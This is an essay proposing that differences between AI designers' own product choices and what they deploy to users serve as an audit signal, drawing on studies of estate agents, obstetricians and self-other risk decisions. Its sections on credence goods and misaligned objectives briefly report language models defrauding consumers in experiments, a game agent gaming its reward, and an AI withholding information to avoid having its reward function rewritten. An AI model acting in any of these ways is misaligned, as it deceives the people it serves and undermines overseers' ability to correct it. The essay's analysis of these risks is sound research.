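# Differences between what AI designers choose for themselves and what they deploy to users, as an audit signal

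## What it means for a designer to choose differently for themselves

People who design products or sell advice do not always choose for themselves what they give their customers. Economists have measured this difference among estate agents and obstetricians, and have traced part of it to how those professions earn their money. The same comparison is possible inside companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products. In an invented example, an engineer at a chatbot company works on a feature that messages users who have not opened the app for a day, inviting them to resume their last conversation. The feature is on by default, but the engineer and most of the team have turned it off on their own phones.

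Suppose an engineer turns off the notifications that their company's chatbot sends to users. The engineer may dislike all notifications, or may spend all day with the chatbot and want a break from it in the evening. It might also be that the people who know the feature best think it does users no good, and that the company ships it because it brings users back. An auditor could not tell from the difference alone which explanation is right, but would know where to look next. This makes the difference an audit signal, which is a measurement that gives a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault. Auditing AI products this way is still only a proposal, and no one appears to have published a trial of it.

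### The definition

A self-other gap is a measurable difference between what people choose for themselves and what they choose, recommend or set for others. For a single option, such as having the reminder on, let *D* be the share of designers who choose it and *U* the share of comparable users who have it. Then:

gap = *D* − *U*

If 30% of the team keep the reminder on and 95% of comparable users have it on, the gap is −65 percentage points. A negative gap means designers avoid something their users have, while a positive gap means they keep something users mostly lack.

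"Designer" here covers anyone who shapes the product, including executives, engineers and testers. Any figure has to name its group, because an executive knows the business plan while a tester knows how the product fails. For users, the definition counts what they *have*, because the company chose the settings for anyone who never opened the settings page. Those defaults are part of its deployment choice, meaning the model, version, default settings and features it gives people. The users also have to be comparable to the designers in age, occupation, hours of use and whatever else affects the choice. Otherwise, subtracting one group's figure from the other's mostly measures what sort of person works at an AI company.

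### Five kinds of gap

In the invented case, staff and the public use the same app and the same model, and only their settings differ. This kind of difference is the easiest to interpret, because users could have changed the same settings the engineer did.

A version gap exists when staff run a model or a build (a particular compiled version of a program) that the public does not get. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some internal models are later released publicly and others never leave the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the usual definition of internal deployment as use by the developer alone, and counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, even if the public can also use it. This broader definition suits the paper's focus on how much autonomy models have inside companies and what controls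 surround them. The exclusive definition is more useful for studying a self-other gap, because there is no gap to measure when staff and the public have the same model.

Companies also have reasons for a version gap that have little to do with whether the public product is good for people. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), competition gives them strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for work that is too valuable or too risky to expose. One of its hypothetical examples is an internal system that studies users' interaction patterns and emotional responses to adjust how much they use a product. Such a system would matter a good deal to users, but staff would not be picking something better for themselves.

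Staff may instead use a different product, from a rival or from another part of the same firm. Microsoft's internal email once ran on Xenix, a version of Unix, and only the employees working on Microsoft Mail used it. The gap of nearly 100 percentage points between what staff used and what the company sold could reflect a low opinion of Microsoft Mail, or just the needs of a very large company.

Designers and users may also spend very different amounts of time with a product, even when they have the same version and settings. *D* and *U* are then the shares of each group above some threshold, such as an hour of conversation a day outside work. Data on designers sometimes exists already. In a staff survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Measuring a gap would require asking comparable engineers elsewhere the same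 question, and a figure about work is poor evidence of what people do outside it.

The remaining kind is the advice designers give their partners, parents and children about what to use or avoid. This is not strictly a choice for oneself, but the adviser wants the other person to do well and usually earns nothing from the advice. It also avoids a weakness in the other comparisons, which is that the designer may not resemble the product's users. If an engineer builds a tutoring app for ten-year-olds, the engineer's own ten-year-old is a comparable user.

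### Hypocrisy, taste and testing

Hypocrisy requires a stated belief that the speaker's conduct contradicts, so none of these gaps is hypocrisy by itself. An engineer who switches the reminder off and has never praised it is not a hypocrite, but an executive who tells reporters that it comforts lonely people and switches it off at home may be one. Both add the same amount to the gap. Whether staff are hypocrites for running a newer model, preferring a rival's product, logging few hours or warning their parents off the app likewise depends on what they have said in public. Hypocrisy can also occur without a gap, as when a company preaches moderation while its staff and users both talk to the chatbot until two in the morning.

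Personal taste can produce most kinds of gap, but seldom a version gap, because the company usually decides who gets which build. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, gave an example in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A feature called remote control connects a phone or browser to a session running on the user's own computer. Wu never needs it, preferring to start tasks from a phone and run them in the cloud, and at first did not really see the point of it. After its release, many users told Wu that they rely on it every night. This difference in use doesn't put anyone's welfare in question. A good comparison group accounts for much of the effect of taste. If programmers outside the company switch off the reminder as often as the engineers do, the gap closes when *U* is taken from those programmers.

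Ordinary product testing mostly produces version gaps. Companies commonly have staff use their own products, a practice known as dogfooding, or "ant fooding" at Anthropic. Anthropic gives new Claude Code features first to employees and some early customers, and ships a feature only if enough people inside the company keep using it. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that staff already had a build running on a rewritten version of Bun, a piece of underlying software. Willison then noticed that the public seemed to have had it for weeks. When a gap closes without the engineer noticing, it comes from the release schedule. Testing can also distort other kinds of gap, because staff switch on experimental settings, study rivals' products, log hours as part of their job, and give trial copies to relatives.

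Dogfooding also limits what we can infer from a small gap. A car dealer who requires salespeople to drive the dealership's brand learns nothing about which car they would buy. *D* is informative only if designers were free to choose differently.

### Why a designer's choice might be informative

Two ideas from economics explain why designers' private choices might be worth collecting. One is the principal-agent problem, the conflict of interest that can arise when one person acts for another. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal hires an agent to perform a service and make some of the decisions. A homeowner who goes abroad and pays a builder by the day has this problem, because the owner wants the kitchen finished and the builder earns more the longer it takes. The owner can pay someone to check on the work (monitoring),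 and the builder can put up money as a guarantee against delay (bonding). The job will probably still take longer than the owner would like, and economists call the loss from that delay the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

A chatbot's user is in the homeowner's position whenever the company decides what the model recommends or which features are on by default. The analogy is loose, because the contract may be no more than a page of terms and many users pay nothing. The engineer is also an agent of the company, whose managers are agents of its shareholders; Jensen and Meckling find agency costs at every level of an organisation. So when the engineer sets the reminder to "on" as an employee and to "off" as a private person, we are comparing one person's decisions under two sets of incentives. Gabriel,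 Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Refusing to help make poisons, for example, is a good default even though it goes against some users' wishes.

Diverging interests do less harm where customers can see what they are getting. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) classifies goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality. Buyers know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before paying, and learn about a wine by drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three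 ways this can go wrong: the customer gets too little treatment, gets too much, or gets the right treatment but pays for a more expensive one.

They also note that the problem may disappear for a customer who can make the diagnosis unaided. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. In the notation above, *D* was three quarters of *U*. The proposed audit is appealing because a designer's relationship to a chatbot is roughly like a physician's to an operation.

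AI products resemble credence goods because people consult them about things they cannot check. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) uses the example of a parent who asks a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot) to recommend a family car. Good advice must meet the parent's firm requirements, use accurate facts and balance preferences in a defensible way. If the parent asks for an "SUV or minivan" and the model considers only SUVs, the parent gets a decent SUV and may never learn that a minivan would have suited the family better.

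In the experimental markets for expert services in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), selfish experts could halve the combined gain of consumers and experts. Each consumer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only the small problem; an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the consumer, and staying away is worth 1.6. If consumers can neither verify the treatment nor hold the expert liable, a purely selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. A consumer who foresees this expects to gain ½ × 10 − *p* from a visit at price *p*. Prices are whole numbers, so the consumer goes only if *p* is 3 or less, and competition drives the price down to 3. The consumer then gains 2 on average and the expert 1, for a total of 3. Giving everyone the treatment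 they needed would have produced 6.

Human experts in these markets generally behaved better than the theory predicts. Language models in the same role consistently tried to defraud consumers unless their instructions included some concern for others. Efficiency rose sharply when human experts could hand the work to a model and choose its objective, but only if consumers could see which objective they had chosen. The models are old, but users of real products can still rarely see the objective behind the advice they get. What designers choose for themselves would be indirect evidence of that objective.

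AI assistance is less like a credence good when users can check the result, as when a programmer runs the code a model writes to see whether it works. The resemblance is strongest for medical or financial advice, and for slow effects such as what a year of daily reminders does to someone's evenings. Even in these cases, not every designer knows more than the user. An engineer who has seen the results of the company's experiments on the reminder can make an informed choice about using it, unlike one who works on the billing page.

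### What a choice reveals

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring a person's judgement from their behaviour. In the simplest form of this method, economists assume that a person who takes one thing when another was on offer finds the first at least as good. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only that evening would wrongly conclude that she prefers no dessert to an apple. Choices depend on the other options, on manners and on what the chooser believes will follow, so if an engineer switches off a reminder, someone has to ask why before treating that as evidence of the engineer's opinion of reminders.

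The method is even less reliable on the users' side. In this audit, user welfare means what is good for users in their own informed and considered judgement, rather than what they click on. This is close to what philosophers call ideally considered preferences, the ones a person would have after thinking clearly and calmly with all the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. An informed designer's choice is one possible but imperfect stand-in, because it reflects the relevant information but not the user's circumstances or values.

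### Three meanings of a misaligned objective

The proposed audit is meant to detect products that serve an objective other than their users' welfare. This objective can be the company's aim, the metric its engineers use to train or select the model, or a goal the model has acquired.

A company's aim might be subscriptions, market share or advertising revenue. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating a firm as a person with motives, because a firm's behaviour is the outcome of many people's conflicting objectives, much as a price is the outcome of a market. "The company's aim" is therefore best read as shorthand for what its incentives and decision rules reliably favour. A firm can ship the reminder because it increases return visits, even if no employee wanted to waste users' time.

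The metric is the quantity that training or selection pushes up. It might be a reward function, which assigns a score to each thing a system could do, or the result of an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. They think this is routine and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons that no contract covers every contingency. Nobody foresees everything, and some of what matters is too costly or too hard to specify. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

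A metric can mislead a designer even when the designer's aim is good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' well-being but infers what they want from what they do. People eat another crisp or watch another video on impulse, and sometimes regret it. Rising engagement may therefore mean that users are better off or that they are making more of their decisions on impulse, and even a detailed A/B test may not show which.

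Acquired goals are the goals a trained model actually pursues, which may match neither the company's aim nor the metric. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the possibility that an AI system withholds information to keep its current reward function because it predicts that people may rewrite it.

A self-other gap can be evidence about the company's aim and about the metric because designers know something about both. They attend meetings, see the dashboards and remember which version won the test and on what measure, and they can act on that knowledge by changing a setting on the product they use at home. A gap does not by itself distinguish a bad aim from a bad metric, and how far it supports either conclusion needs formal treatment. It provides almost no evidence about goals the model has acquired, because a goal that designers have not detected cannot influence what they choose for themselves.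 Engineers who use the same model as the public will leave it running just as the public does. The exception is a goal that somebody has partly noticed. Testers who had seen a model behave oddly might decline to give it access to their own email, and an auditor who found that the whole testing team had done so would have good reason to ask what they saw.

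## Estate agents and obstetricians: differences traced to incentives

Estate agents are the closest precedent for comparing designers with users, because they sell houses both for clients and for themselves. An agent earns only a small part of any increase in the price of a client's house, but keeps nearly all of it when the house is their own. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) compared the two kinds of sale in suburban Chicago. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than similar homes belonging to clients, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Here *D* and *U* are average prices and waiting times instead of shares, but the comparison works in the same way.

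### What an agent gains by waiting

American sellers in this period usually paid a commission of 6%, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent split equally. The seller's agent then passed about half of that 3% to their firm and kept 1.5% of the price. NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, works through the case of a $300,000 house. Suppose that waiting another week is certain to bring an offer 3.7% higher, which adds $11,100 to the price:

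- The owner keeps 94% of the increase, or $10,434.
- The owner's agent keeps 1.5% of it, or about $167.

If another week of advertising and viewings costs the agent more than $167 in money and time, the agent does better when the owner accepts today's offer. Levitt and Syverson calculate that an agent with costs of $200 a week would need the price to rise by $13,333 to break even.

Owners may know about this conflict and still follow the advice. In Levitt and Syverson's model, the owner and the agent both want a reasonably high price, and the agent knows far more about what the house is worth. A poorly informed owner does better by following slightly distorted advice than by guessing, so knowing about the conflict doesn't remove the loss.

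### The Chicago sales

The data cover 98,038 sales of detached houses in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002. In 3,330 of them, the listings database identified the seller as an estate agent. Levitt and Syverson left out houses that sold twice within three years, because many would have been renovation projects, and people who renovate houses for a living often hold an agent's licence.

Even on the same block, agents' homes sold for $48,445 more on average, but they were also larger and newer. Levitt and Syverson therefore used regression to estimate the differences between houses with the same recorded features. After adjusting for size, suburb and year, they found that agents' homes sold for 4.8% more and took 17 days longer to sell. Adjusting for the house's age, style and fittings as well reduced these differences to 4.2% and 11 days. They then added words from the written descriptions,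 and finally compared only houses on the same block, which left 3.7% and 9.5 days. The 3.7% premium is about $7,700 on the median house, which sold for $208,000.

The extra days were important to their argument because the houses should have sold faster if agents had simply owned nicer ones or worked harder at selling them. Greater patience among agents would explain both the price and the wait, but it is an unlikely explanation because a client who gave up 3.7% to sell 9.5 days sooner would be discounting the future at about 140% a year, and few people are that impatient.

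Levitt and Syverson also tested whether the gap was wider where agents had a greater information advantage. Owners on a street of near-identical houses can learn a lot from their neighbours' sale prices. The premium was 2.3% on the most uniform blocks and 4.3% on the most mixed. The internet later gave owners easy access to sale prices, and the premium fell from 4.9% in 1992–1995 to 2.9% in 2000–2002, while the extra wait fell from over two weeks to two and a half days.

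A further test looked at buyers without their own agent, who probably know less and might overpay. The premium on agents' own homes rose from 3.3% to 5.2% when they sold to these buyers, but the price of clients' homes did not rise. The seller's agent collects both halves of the commission in these sales, and so has a strong reason not to risk the deal by bargaining hard for the client.

### Omitted-variable bias

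A regression can adjust only for features that someone has recorded and put into the model. If agents' homes are better in some way that the model leaves out, the estimate will attribute the value of that feature to the agent. This is omitted-variable bias. In the simplest case:

apparent premium = true premium + (effect of the missing feature on price × how much more common it is in agents' homes)

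Suppose a new kitchen adds 10% to a home's price, and 45% of agents' homes have one compared with 20% of clients' homes. A model that doesn't account for kitchens will show a 2.5% premium on agents' homes (10% × 0.25), even if agents treat their clients' homes exactly as they treat their own.

Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, argue that much of the estate agents' premium arose in this way. In their example, two Phoenix houses, each with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and about 1,500 square feet, sold within two weeks of each other in the same neighbourhood, one for $167,000 and the other for $139,900. Details found only in the written descriptions explained the difference: the more expensive house had new kitchen cabinets and remodelled bathrooms, and the cheaper one needed cosmetic work.

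Levitt and Syverson had also used such descriptions, but with a list of only 61 words and phrases, many of them vague praise such as "beautiful" and "amazing". Liu and colleagues started from the 2,000 most common words and used LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find words that predicted the price and again to find words that predicted whether the owner was an agent. The second run catches words that the first would miss but that could still bias the estimate because they appear so often in agents' listings. Together the two runs selected more than 1,000 words in each city.

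The sales came from Phoenix in 2000–2013 and Atlanta in 2007–2016. These are the estimated premiums for agents' own homes, with each set of words added to the same recorded features:

| City | No description | Levitt and Syverson's words | Words selected by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 4.0% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Atlanta | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Adding a thousand variables to a model can change an estimate by chance. To check whether this had happened, Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that each house had another house's text. The premium returned to almost exactly what it had been without any text, so the reduction came from the information about the houses in their descriptions.

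### What remains of the estate agents' premium

The published version of this work, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the premiums "dissipate" and that earlier researchers mistook omitted-variable bias for a market distortion. The 2018 figures support a weaker conclusion. The remaining 1.7% premium in Phoenix, about $3,500 on the median house there, is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Atlanta's 1.2% is not significant, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2% to 3.6%, which includes both no premium and one nearly as large as Chicago's.

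The results for waiting times weaken the original argument more. Liu and colleagues found that agents' homes generally took no longer to sell, except in Phoenix during the housing bust, where there was weak evidence of a longer wait. Without a longer wait, there isn't a strong reason to reject the simpler explanation that agents own better houses. The test on mixed and uniform blocks is also less convincing than it appears, because hidden differences in quality would also produce a smaller premium on uniform blocks, where an agent's home can't be much better than the neighbours'.

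To allow for features they could not observe, Levitt and Syverson assumed that these were related to agent ownership in the same way as the features they could observe. On that assumption, they projected that a complete set of controls would still leave a premium of 3.4%. The Phoenix results make the assumption doubtful, because adding the descriptions cut the premium by more than half while raising the share of price variation explained by the model only from 90.1% to 92.9%.

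Controlling for the descriptions may also remove too much. Listings for agents' own homes mentioned new features more often, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that agents improve their homes before selling. An agent might replace the worktops in their own kitchen but tell clients not to bother, because the agent would earn almost nothing from a client's improvements. An auditor would want to detect that difference, among others, but adjusting for worktops removes it from the estimate. The right comparison would adjust for the house's condition before the agent began preparing it for sale, which a listing does not describe.

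Not everyone accepts that the premium is an artefact. In the conference programme for the American Real Estate and Urban Economics Association's *Agency Problems* (2019), Lin, Liu and Xie report that agents still sell their own homes at a premium, and that the premium is much larger when agents collude. The programme gives no figures, so their finding is hard to weigh against the results from Phoenix and Atlanta.

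The original claim is most plausible for the early 1990s, when buyers had to visit an agent's office to see which houses were for sale. Liu and colleagues accept that agents almost certainly had an information advantage then, and their data start later. For more recent sales, a premium of 1% to 2% is a better estimate than 3.7%, and part of that smaller premium could reflect unrecorded differences in quality.

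### Doctors who give birth

Childbirth allows a different comparison. A doctor who has a baby is another doctor's patient, so the decision to operate usually begins with someone else's recommendation. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) therefore compared informed clients with less informed ones, whereas the Chicago study compared what professionals did for themselves with what they did for others. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to study users who are AI specialists at other companies. This approach still tests whether professionals take advantage of what their clients don't know, and it has the practical merit that the informed clients have no stake in the business that serves them.

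Under fee-for-service payment, in which a doctor charges for each procedure, American obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. Medicare, a public insurance programme, paid them an average of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal delivery. A caesarean also takes less time on average. A 1999 study by Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, cited by Johnson and Rehavi, suggests that fees affect how often doctors perform the operation. Among patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, a $100 increase in the extra fee for a caesarean raised the caesarean rate by 0.7 percentage points.

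Johnson and Rehavi use a simple model to show how money and information interact. Let *z* be the level of medical need above which a caesarean is best for the patient. Let *π* be the extra profit from operating, and *p* the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that the patient can judge the advice. Informed patients refuse an unnecessary operation and think worse of a doctor who suggests one, while uninformed patients do as the doctor recommends. In the simplest version of the model, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean to any patient whose need is above:

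*z* − *π*(1 − *p*) / 2*p*

If the patient is certain to be informed (*p* = 1), the profit doesn't affect the threshold, which is medically correct. At *p* = 0.8 the threshold falls by only an eighth of *π*, but at *p* = 0.25 it falls by one and a half times *π*, and more patients have operations they don't need. If caesareans lose money, *π* is negative and the threshold rises, so uninformed patients have too few of them.

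To test this, Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records with the state's register of doctors, and added Texas birth records that listed parents' occupations. They studied first births to women aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a degree. The California sample had about 580,000 births, of which 3,286 were to doctors.

In Californian hospitals where caesareans usually paid more, doctors who gave birth had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points lower than that of other educated women, after adjusting for age, health and other characteristics, making them 7% less likely to have the operation. In Texas they were 8.5% less likely. Johnson and Rehavi summarise the overall effect as about 10%, slightly above these main estimates.

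Planned caesareans were equally common among doctors and other mothers in California. The whole difference came from caesareans begun after labour had started, which were 11% less common among doctors. A general dislike of surgery would probably have reduced planned operations too. Medical guidelines are often vague about when to stop a slow labour and operate, and a patient in labour can seldom get a second opinion, so the obstetrician's advice has more influence.

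Some of the gap could arise because doctors, as patients, choose hospitals or obstetricians that operate less often. When Johnson and Rehavi compared women within the same hospital, the gap shrank by about a fifth in California and a quarter in Texas. Later Texas records also identified the obstetrician. Among patients of the same obstetrician, doctors were still 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean, so most of the gap arose after the patient had chosen whom to see.

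Relevant knowledge also mattered. In Texas, doctors whose specialties involved surgery, anaesthesia or the care of mothers and babies had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-doctors when they gave birth. For doctors in other specialties, the difference was about 1 point. Deference to colleagues' status alone would not explain this gap, because it should have benefited a geriatrician as much as a surgeon.

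### Comparing hospitals with different payment incentives

Doctors still differ from other patients in ways that birth records don't show. They may tolerate risk better or be in more of a hurry to return to work. To separate such traits from the obstetrician's financial motive, Johnson and Rehavi used hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that also provides the care. About 15% of Californian births took place in these hospitals. Nearly all the HMO's doctors were on salary, and groups of doctors who kept costs under budget could earn extra. The HMO also paid the hospitals' costs, so it lost money on each avoidable caesarean.

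The share of births by caesarean in California, before any adjustment, was:

| Type of hospital | Doctors giving birth | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Not owned by the HMO | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Owned by the HMO | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans than other mothers in hospitals where the operation brought in money, but more in the HMO's hospitals, where it cost money. After adjustment, other mothers' rate was almost 5 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than in the others, while doctors' rate was about the same in both. The model predicts this pattern if informed patients can resist the incentive and uninformed patients can't.

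The comparison subtracts one gap from the other. If some fixed trait lowers doctors' caesarean rate by 2 points in both kinds of hospital, it cancels out, and only effects that change with the payment system remain. With the Chicago houses, the effect of agents' better kitchens would have cancelled out in the same way if some agents had worked under a contract that gave them no reason to hurry.

The method fails if different sorts of doctors choose different insurers. Johnson and Rehavi found that doctors and other mothers travelled similar distances to give birth, and that the pattern was similar among women who used their nearest hospital, although those estimates were less precise. They could not rule out sorting for other reasons. The sample also included only 520 births to doctors in HMO-owned hospitals, so the claim that payment had no effect on the treatment doctors received is less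 certain than the finding that it affected the treatment of other mothers.

### Did informed patients do better?

Outside the HMO's hospitals, the informed choice also seems to have been the better one. Johnson and Rehavi found that severe tears were 1.15 percentage points less common among doctors giving birth (the average was 8.9%), and infections were 1.17 points less common (the average was 4.5%). Fewer of their babies had injuries from delivery or needed a breathing tube, though the evidence for this was weaker. The doctors' hospital charges were also about 2.6% lower.

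In the HMO's hospitals, non-doctors had fewer caesareans than similar women elsewhere, but more severe tears and more heavy bleeding after birth. Patients who were doctors seem to have avoided the extra bleeding. Babies in these hospitals had fewer infections and injuries, but more of them needed help with breathing. The lower caesarean rate was therefore not clearly better for patients, though a woman might reasonably accept some of these risks to avoid abdominal surgery.

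Johnson and Rehavi consider several other explanations for the full set of results. Doctors might avoid caesareans because they lose income when they take time off, but self-employed women, who also lose income, had about the same caesarean rate as other educated women. Fear of lawsuits might lead obstetricians to operate more on patients who seem likely to sue, but the results were similar in California and Texas, which have very different malpractice laws. They could not exclude professional courtesy, in which obstetricians take more care with a colleague.

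### Evidence from Norway and Ontario

In Norway, however, expert patients had caesareans more often than other parents. Grytten, Skau and Sørensen (2011), in *Do expert patients get better treatment than others?*, found this for obstetricians, midwives and doctors in a study of all births in the country from 1967 to 2005. Differences between educational groups were large at the start of the period and shrank considerably over time.

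This does not necessarily contradict the Californian results. If Norwegian doctors had an incentive to limit hospital costs, *π* was negative, and the model predicts more caesareans for informed patients, as in the HMO's hospitals. Grytten and colleagues don't entirely reject this explanation, but they prefer another, that well-meaning doctors treat experts better because experts are better at explaining their symptoms and wishes. In that case, a gap could exist without anyone's interests conflicting with the patient's. The Norwegian study also shows why an analyst should establish the direction of the incentive before looking at the gap, because someone who worked it out afterwards could explain a higher rate as easily as a lower one.

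Doctors' stated choices may also differ from their actual ones. In earlier surveys, almost no obstetricians in Norway or Denmark said they would choose a caesarean for themselves without a strict medical reason. *Cesarean section* (Finsen, Storeheier and Aasland, 2008) looked instead at how Norwegian obstetricians' own children had been born. Its subtitle is "Norwegian women do as obstetricians do - not as obstetricians say".

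In Ontario, where a public plan pays for maternity care, the gap almost disappears. *Evaluation of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians* (Cusimano, Baxter et al., 2022) compared 10,489 births to doctors with 298,638 births to women in high-income neighbourhoods. The caesarean rate was 30.2% for the doctors and 29.6% for the other women. These rates are unadjusted and come from a study of complications. The doctors were older and healthier than the other women, so an adjusted comparison might find a gap in either direction. Public funding also doesn't guarantee neutral incentives, because Ontario's doctors bill the plan for their work.

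The Ontario results suggest that avoiding caesareans may have contributed little to the better health of Californian doctors' babies. Doctors in Ontario had just as many caesareans as other mothers, but severe illness was still less common among their newborns, at 5.3% compared with 6.2%. The difference remained after adjusting for the mother's age, health and type of delivery. Serious complications among the mothers did not differ significantly once Cusimano and colleagues adjusted for age.

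## When the difference is innocent, and when bad advice shows no difference

Doctors choose differently for themselves and for patients even when no payment depends on the answer. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, surveyed two representative samples of American primary care physicians. Each doctor read about a case of either colon cancer or avian flu with two treatment options. One gave a better chance of survival but a higher risk of unpleasant side effects than the other. The researchers randomly asked some doctors what they would choose if they were the patient, and the others what they would recommend to a patient.

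| Scenario | Chose the deadlier option for themselves | Recommended it to a patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | About 38% | 24.5% | About 13 points |
| Avian flu | 62.9% | 48.5% | 14.4 points |

Random assignment removes the main difficulty with the Chicago house sales. The doctors who answered as patients had, on average, the same training and appetite for risk as those who answered as advisers, so a hidden difference like the estate agent's better kitchen can't explain the gap. Neither group had a fee at stake. The act of recommending must have changed the answers, and the difference was more than six times the 2.1-point gap in Californian caesarean rates. But the illnesses were hypothetical, and Norwegian obstetricians' stated preferences about childbirth poorly predicted how they had their own children.

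### Why advice differs from choice

One explanation is that people weigh many considerations when choosing for themselves but focus on the most important one when advising someone else. With cancer, that is probably survival. A doctor who imagines being the patient may also think about living with the side effects and find that hard to bear.

Omission bias, the tendency to accept a larger risk from doing nothing over a smaller risk from acting, may also contribute. An example is refusing a vaccine that is safer than the disease. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked people to imagine themselves as a patient, a doctor treating one patient, a medical director writing guidelines or a parent, to test whether people are more willing to intervene when deciding for someone else. If so, choices for oneself and for others would differ wherever doing nothing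 is the deadlier option.

A gap between what doctors choose and what they recommend doesn't show which choice is better. A doctor who accepts a higher risk of death to avoid side effects may be giving in to a fear that would fade, or may be taking seriously some years of discomfort that advisers overlook. The better choice depends on how much the patient minds each outcome, which a survey of doctors can't measure. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that doctors' recommendations would sometimes be more objective than their own choices, and therefore better, but not always. Timothy Quill, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, in effect treated this difference as an audit signal when he advised doctors who notice such a gap to examine themselves for cognitive bias.

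A similar gap could easily arise at an AI company. Suppose a programming assistant asks permission before it deletes a file, and most of the engineers who built it have turned that request off. The interruptions annoy them every day, and they are unlikely to lose a file. When they set the default for a million users, they think mainly about lost files. The gap might be very large, but nobody is exploiting the users, who have the more cautious setting and can change it.

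### Experiments on deciding for others

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. Polman and Wu (2020) pooled the results in a meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk*, and found that people take slightly more risk for others on average (*d* = 0.10). Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.10 means that a random person choosing for someone else takes more risk than a random person choosing for themselves about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

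The average effect is small, but some effects are large. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that Polman and Wu's figures for hypothetical scenarios with high stakes ranged from −0.66 to −0.78. At that size, the 53% falls to about 30%, so people are much more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and separated them by subject. Their measure, *g*, is *d* with a correction for small samples:

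| Type of decision | Studies | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Compared with choices for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | No clear difference |
| Medical | 11 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.11 | Less risk for others |
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 | More risk for others |
| Financial | 31 | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 | No clear difference |

People will encourage a friend to ask someone out when they would not dare to themselves, but they prefer the safer treatment for a friend who is ill. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people choose for others according to what society approves of, which may be boldness in romance and caution in medicine. In financial choices, participants took less risk for others than for themselves when the experimenters described the options as losses (*g* = −0.26), and slightly more when they described them as gains (*g* = 0.16),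 although the second result just missed statistical significance.

The analysis covers only decisions in which the other person had no say, and leaves out advice, so it is more relevant to a company's default settings than to a chatbot's recommendations. It is an imperfect guide to both, because the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical and most of the financial ones involved very small sums. People may also choose differently when they have to answer for the result. In one investment experiment that Batteux and colleagues describe, participants took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable.

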